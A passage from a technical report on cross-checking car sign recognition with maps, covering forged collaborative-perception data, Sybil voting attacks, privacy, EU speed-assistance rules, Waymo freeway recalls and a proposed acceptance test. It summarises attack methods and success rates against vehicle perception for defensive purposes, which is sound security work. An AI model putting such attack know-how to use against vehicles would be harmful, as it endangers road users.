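A car can use the same comparison without waiting for a majority. For example, if its camera system has disagreed with the others at a sign since Tuesday, the car should give its camera less weight there. The database therefore has to store which system made each report and when, as well as the majority answer.

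### Vehicles that send false data

The discussion so far has assumed that the reporting cars are honest. Researchers have studied dishonest cars mainly in collaborative perception, where cars combine their sensor data to detect vehicles and other objects. These studies don't cover signs, so their success rates don't apply to sign reports.

Zhang and colleagues simulated groups of three to five cars that shared lidar data. One car in each group sent forged data to make another car detect a vehicle that wasn't there, or miss one that was. These attacks succeeded in at least 86% of cases.

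Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection or CAD, has each car share a simple map of the ground around it:

1. Each car marks every area as free, occupied or unknown.
2. The receiving car looks for areas that one car marks as free and another as occupied.
3. It merges the maps, dropping the areas in conflict, though it normally trusts its own observations.
4. It compares the merged map with the objects it has detected. A detected vehicle in a free area may be an invention, and an occupied area with no detected object may mean that someone has removed one.

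CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 3%. The paper's breakdown by attack shows lower detection rates, about 80% to 85% for invented objects and only 38% to 43% for removed ones. CAD also works only if at least one honest car can see the area in question. It can detect a conflict without showing which car sent false data, and a majority vote to identify that car may fail unless honest cars are in the majority.

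The most relevant result for signs comes from a simpler system in which cars share only finished detections, much as they would share sign readings. Attackers could add a fake object 98.7% of the time but remove a real one only 0.3% of the time. The system accepted any object that at least one car reported, so one correct report was enough to keep a real vehicle among the detections.

A sign system with the same rule would resist the deletion of a stop sign but accept almost any false sign. Requiring a majority would make false signs harder to add but real ones easier to delete. The rule could therefore be stricter for a higher speed limit than for a new stop sign, as with changes to the database.

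#### Small changes that cause braking

A later attack avoids the large contradictions that CAD looks for. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the reported position of a real vehicle by no more than half a metre at a time. Over several frames, the shifts made a car in the next lane seem to be moving into the victim's lane.

In a driving simulator, the victim vehicle braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases, which is the source of the paper's 75% figure. With only 12 cases, the true rate of needless braking could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The vehicle lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. The opposite attack, which made a stopped vehicle seem to be out of the way, delayed the victim's braking in 4 of 10 cases.

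On recorded and simulated traffic, CAD detected only 5% to 13% of these attacks. The team's defence, PoseGuard, compares the cars' data around each important object instead of across the whole scene. It caught 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated traffic, with a false alarm rate of 5%. However, it mainly detects amplification of the forged data. A version of the attack without amplification still moved the object roughly as intended in 42% to 68% of single-frame tests on simulated data, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of those. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose this weaker attack.

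Using different models did not protect against the attack, which succeeded in 87.5% of tests when the victim's model differed from the attacker's and 73.3% when they were the same. Mixed camera systems can help against a sticker because each system processes it separately, but they don't help in the same way when an attacker sends a false result directly.

Forging a sign report would take much less skill than either of these attacks, because the attacker only has to change "50" to "80". A forged report should also be easier to detect. Unlike a passing vehicle, a sign stays in place, so later cars can check the report and a server can request a photograph.

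### One sender posing as many

A majority vote is reliable only if each report comes from a different vehicle. In a Sybil attack, one sender uses many identities. If five honest cars report a stop sign, an attacker with six identities can outvote them. A server that waits for 30 reports before changing an entry does not stop an attacker with 30 identities.

This matters more for sign votes than it did in the 2026 study, where the average overlap between the shifted object and the attacker's intended position rose from 0.53 with one attacker to 0.62 with two, but only to 0.64 with three. In a vote, each additional identity counts fully until the attacker has a majority.

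Certificates make fake identities harder to obtain, but an attacker could still buy several certified radio units or extract keys from scrapped cars. A single vehicle may also hold several valid certificates at once, because vehicles change identity to protect drivers' privacy.

The authority that issues certificates can limit how many a vehicle can use at the same time. If reports go to a database, the authority could also give each vehicle one anonymous voting token per sign per day. The tokens would show that two reports came from different vehicles without identifying the vehicles. However, someone who owns ten certified units could still cast ten votes per sign each day.

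A server can also check whether the reports make physical sense. If thirty cars appear on a quiet street within a minute, with no reports from the roads leading to it, they are probably fake. An attacker could invent whole journeys to get around this, but would then have to report every other sign on the way correctly.

### Privacy

A sign report contains a place and a time, so a series of reports from one car reveals its journey. Removing the driver's name doesn't prevent this. If one anonymous report is made at a sign at 08:00:00 and another at a sign 280 metres further on 20 seconds later, both probably came from the same car travelling at 50 km/h. The first and last reports of the day may reveal where the driver lives.

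For direct messages, ETSI has vehicles change their identifiers from time to time. After a change, the vehicle must also give every detected object a new random number and report the object as newly detected. Otherwise an observer could link the old and new identities through the list of objects. Changing identifiers makes vehicles harder to track, but it also makes it harder for receivers to recognise senders that have sent fake reports before.

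Sign databases can protect privacy more easily, because reports about permanent signs aren't urgent. A car can hold its reports for a day, send them in random order and leave out signs near the start and end of each trip. It can give the date and rough time of day instead of the exact second, which is still enough to show whether a report came before a sticker. But these measures weaken the server's check for impossible journeys, and the delay makes reports useless for a temporary sign that may be gone by tomorrow.

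Vehicles could also report only mismatches, as in the fleet simulation, where they normally uploaded nothing. This would reveal much less about their journeys. But if the server received no reports, it would be unclear whether 50 cars had agreed with the database or none had passed. The server would also lack the older readings that would expose a new sticker. A daily count of cars that agreed, separated by camera system, would keep most of that evidence without storing individual trips.

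The legal grounds for processing personal data in these services are also unclear, according to Traficom (2025), the Finnish transport and communications agency. It recommends starting with infrastructure-to-vehicle messages that contain no personal data. A speed limit broadcast by a roadside unit is one such message, since a car can receive it by short-range radio without sending anything.

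## Current vehicles, legal requirements and a test of the whole check

Some cars already use a map as well as a camera to find the speed limit. They may use the map only to fill in limits where there is no sign, which gives no protection against a false sign. Manufacturers rarely document whether a car also checks the camera's reading against the map, and official tests don't show this either.

### Evidence from manuals

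Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 13 US brands that offer sign reading for evidence that the cars combine the camera with other sources. The documents for 12 of the brands, including every brand whose cars they tested, mentioned only the camera.

The manuals are weak evidence that the cars use no map, because a manual explains how to use a feature and a manufacturer has little reason to describe how its software weighs different inputs. Wang and colleagues had to discover spatial memorization by experiment. The same brand may also use different software in different countries. Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai also sell cars in the European Union, where the rules make it hard to avoid using a map.

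### Speed assistance in the European Union

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and, if the driver exceeds it, either gives a warning or holds the car back. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the technical rules. A car may find the limit from road signs, signals from roadside infrastructure, map data or a mixture of these. The rules cover only speed limits, so they don't require a car to recognise a stop sign.

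Each type of car has to pass two tests that matter here:

- **Sign test.** Inspectors put up at least three different speed limit signs that are not in the car's map. The car must display each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. The purpose is to check that it recognises temporary signs at roadworks, and it may use real-time reports from other vehicles to do so.
- **Road test.** The car drives 400 km on public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. Urban roads, other non-motorway roads and motorways each make up at least a quarter of the route. The car must have the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road.

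A car can therefore have the wrong limit for 40 km of the road test and still pass, though a typical car's error rate could be much lower. Manufacturers have to report how often drivers switch the system off or override the limit, but not how often the limit was wrong. Overrides are a poor measure of errors because drivers also override correct limits.

The NDS Association, a map-industry group, reports that its members believe a camera alone can't reach 90%, because some default limits aren't posted on signs. The group has an interest in selling maps, but the argument is reasonable, so many new EU cars probably use both cameras and maps.

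Neither test includes an attack, so a car that misreads every stickered sign could pass both. The requirements apply only to signs without significant damage, and the regulation lists vandalism as a form of damage.

The sign test also limits how strict a map check can be. A new sign at an unmapped position looks the same to the car as a well-made counterfeit, and a car that rejects every unmapped sign will fail the test. The car must decide no later than two seconds after passing the sign, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h. This deadline applies only to the displayed limit, so a manufacturer could show a new limit of 80 km/h and still keep the automatic cruise control at 50 km/h until another source confirms the change.

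#### Old maps in old cars

Manufacturers that rely on maps must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. At the earlier illustrative change rate of 5% a year, a car that receives a fully current map every January has 2.5% stale entries on average over the year. That is well above 0.34%, the level at which a wrong camera reading and a stale entry were equally likely in the earlier example. When the camera and map disagree, such a car should therefore usually use the camera's reading, so the map does little to correct misreadings caused by stickers.

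After seven years, the manufacturer can charge for updates. If an owner skips three years of updates, about 14% of the map's entries will be out of date, assuming the same rate of change. The car's software needs to track the map's age and give the map less weight as it gets older.

### Robotaxi maps

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it maps each new area in detail, including stop signs, before its cars operate there. The cars compare what their sensors detect with this map to work out their position. They therefore have the data to check signs against the map, but this doesn't show how they respond when the two differ.

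A recall shows how quickly Waymo can change its maps. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) describes an interim remedy that included updating the maps in all 3,791 affected vehicles by the same date.

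An operator that can update its whole fleet this quickly could keep its map's stale share far below that of a privately owned car with yearly updates, but it still has to learn about each change. California's new rules help in emergencies by letting local emergency officials send operators temporary "do not enter" zones, which any driverless car already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. The operator needs to verify who sent each message, because a forged one could remove robotaxis from a whole district.

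### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. Neither the company nor regulators have blamed tampering, but the incidents show that driverless cars can mishandle a temporary change to the road even without an attacker.

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

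Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify pre-planned zones. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

The incidents continued, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one case, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on another freeway.

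California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and knew of no collisions or injuries in them. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

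None of these accounts names an outdated map as a cause, so the case isn't evidence that a map check failed. It is unclear from Waymo's July report whether the cars had any data about the Phoenix closures. But the closures were planned, so a database could have listed them. A car with that data would have had a reason to stay off the ramp even when it failed to recognise the sign.

The second wave of incidents also shows why software fixes need testing. Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the company had changed their software and returned them to the freeways. A similar failure may have occurred with school buses, whose stop signs no map can list. Claims Journal reports that the regulator is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

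### Cybersecurity rules and the law on sign tampering

UN Regulation 155, which applies to new cars in the EU but not in the United States, requires manufacturers to have a system for finding, assessing and reducing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and one sender posing as many vehicles. The list concentrates on digital routes into the vehicle and doesn't include altered road signs. However, manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and sticker attacks would be hard to exclude after nearly a decade of published examples. The regulation doesn't prescribe a map check or a minimum success rate against stickers.

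Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The report discusses altered signs, such as a stop sign with stickers on it, and urges manufacturers to build defences. It recommends testing recognition models throughout a vehicle's life instead of once during development, and preparing plans for handling incidents. It also suggests complying with Regulation 155 as a way to secure the supply chain. These recommendations are not legally binding.

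The report also demonstrates two attacks on a sign recognition model. A sticker-like pattern made the model classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Small changes to pixels across the whole image made it detect more than 100 signs with high confidence. The second attack could overwhelm a map check with false detections, so a manufacturer should test how its software handles a sudden large increase in detected signs.

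Tampering with real signs is already illegal in many places. California's Vehicle Code forbids attaching material to an official sign without authority. In Britain, interfering with a traffic sign is an offence under the Road Traffic Act 1988 if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

The law is less clear on appearing attacks. California also forbids displaying an unofficial sign in view of a highway if it imitates or resembles an official one. But it was mainly software that classified Ma and colleagues' logo-like pictures as signs, so a court might have to decide whether the pictures count as resembling official signs.

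### Why a rooftop test cannot assess a map check

Wang and colleagues tested their stickers on the roof of a car park, where no map lists any signs. This let them rule out a map as the reason most attacks failed, but it also means their results can't show whether a map check works.

In a hiding attack on the roof, the camera detects no sign and the map lists none. Even a perfect cross-check therefore finds no mismatch, and the car behaves as it would without the check.

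In an appearing attack, a strict check would reject the false sign because the map has no entry for it. It would also reject a genuine sign in the same place, so the rejection wouldn't show that the car can tell the two apart. Testing a misclassification attack has a similar problem, because the map has no correct limit for the car park to compare with the wrong one. If the car's position is slightly off, the car might look up the limit for the street beside the car park.

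In the rooftop tests, the cars displayed the clean signs on every run even though the signs were not in the map, so none of the cars required a map entry before showing a sign. They could still have used a map in a weaker way, for example to supply a limit when the camera found none. The EU's sign test cannot detect this weaker use either, because its signs are also not in the map.

### An acceptance test for the whole check

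An acceptance test for a cross-check needs signs that the car's database already lists. A manufacturer can set up a closed track and load a matching test database into the car. An outside tester could use a closed stretch of public road, with the authority's permission. The tester can find out whether the map lists a speed limit there by covering the sign, clearing the car's memory of earlier drives and checking whether the car still displays the limit.

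The test should include normal road speeds. On every run, the tester should log the camera's detections, the car's estimated position, the database entry it looked up, its decision, and its speed and braking. The table gives the additional measurements for each condition.

| Condition | Set-up | Correct result | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean mapped signs | Stop signs and several speed limits, by day and night | The car accepts every sign | Genuine signs wrongly rejected; delay before acceptance |
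| Mapped signs with patches | Hiding and misclassification patches, plus plain patches of the same size | The car follows the real sign | How often the patch fooled the camera; how often the check then corrected it |
| Appearing attacks | False signs on a billboard and a moving van, with no database entry | The car doesn't brake hard or adopt the false limit | False signs accepted; loss of speed; hardest braking |
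| Planted stale entries | Signs that the tester has removed, added or changed since the last database update | The car follows the road | Genuine signs wrongly rejected; time until the car accepts the change |
| Temporary signs | A roadworks limit, a ramp closure and a worker's stop sign | The car obeys each one | Genuine signs wrongly rejected, or forgotten when a truck blocks the view |
| False position | Simulated satellite signals that place the car on a parallel road, suddenly or gradually | The car stops relying on the database | Time until detection; wrong entries used; genuine signs wrongly rejected |
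| Lost connection | No data for a day, a week and a month while signs change | The car uses stored entries and gives old ones less weight | Age of the entries; genuine new signs wrongly rejected |
| Forged reports | False senders on a private copy of the server, in growing numbers | The server keeps the correct entry | Number of senders needed to change an entry; time to restore it; honest reports and genuine signs rejected |

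A US tester can put a box over the antenna for the false-position runs, as Southwest Research Institute did. Some of the forged reports should have valid signatures, and some should be replays of genuine messages.

The temporary-sign runs need to include a blocked view, because a truck can hide a road worker holding a stop sign. A similar obstruction preceded the collision that led to Waymo's other November recall. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer.

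#### Making sure the patch fools the camera

A patch tests the check only if it fools the camera, because otherwise there is no error to correct. Most published attacks failed on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested, so a tester who only copied those attacks could complete the whole programme without testing the check.

The manufacturer can avoid this by feeding false readings directly into the software that compares the camera with the map. It can then try thousands of cases, including false limits that are plausible for the road. Runs with printed patches are still necessary, because they show how the reading changes as the car approaches.

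Tests should report separately the share of all stickers that succeed and the share that succeed among those that fool the camera. Suppose 5% of stickers fool the camera and the check misses 20% of the resulting errors. Then 1% of all stickers succeed, but an attacker who has already found a sticker that fools this camera succeeds 20% of the time. The second rate is therefore a better guide to the risk from a careful attacker.

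#### Pairing stickers with genuine changes

A car that always follows its map would do perfectly against stickers on mapped signs, and a car that always follows its camera would do perfectly on genuine changes. Neither has a useful check. The tester can expose both by running the conditions in pairs:

1. The database lists 50. The real sign also says 50, but a sticker makes the camera read it as 80.
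2. The database lists 50. The authority has changed the limit, and the camera correctly reads the new sign as 80.

The camera and the database disagree in the same way in both runs, but the correct limit is 50 in the first and 80 in the second. A car that always follows the camera, or always follows the database, gets one run in each pair right. The tester should therefore count only the pairs in which the car gets both runs right, so that either design scores zero.

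A car can't do well on these pairs without more evidence, so the test has to supply some. In the second run, the tester could send the car a signed official update or genuine reports from other vehicles. For a few pairs, the tester should send no such evidence and check whether the car chooses the safer speed while it is uncertain.

Some tests should also combine attacks. For example, a patch that makes the car misread a sign could be paired with a false position that matches the misreading, or a hidden stop sign with forged reports that have removed it from the map. A check that handles each attack alone may still fail when the camera reading and the map lookup are both wrong.

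The tester should also record how long each response lasts and whether one sticker leaves the automated functions off after the car has passed the sign.

#### How many runs are enough

If a car passes n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
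| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three runs can show that a check is bad but are too few to show that it is good. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, and they estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. A manufacturer can spread the runs over several days, test clean and attacked signs in random order, and record the light on each run.

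Measuring how often the check wrongly rejects genuine signs requires the largest sample, because a car passes so many signs. The manufacturer can test on ordinary roads, which have thousands more different signs than a track can provide. It can run the check in the background on test cars, recording the decisions without acting on them, and have people review photographs of every sign the check would have rejected. If each car passes 100 signs a day, 30 cars on different routes would collect 3,000 signs in one day.

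Even if the car wrongly rejects none of those 3,000 signs, the true rate could be 0.1%, which would mean each car rejects one genuine sign every ten days. The manufacturer should count stop signs separately, since they will be a small part of the sample and wrongly rejecting one could send the car straight through a junction.

A pass applies only to the camera, software and map supplier that were tested. If any of these changes, the manufacturer should repeat the test with patches and roadworks layouts that its engineers haven't used before, because they may have fixed only the cases they already knew about.
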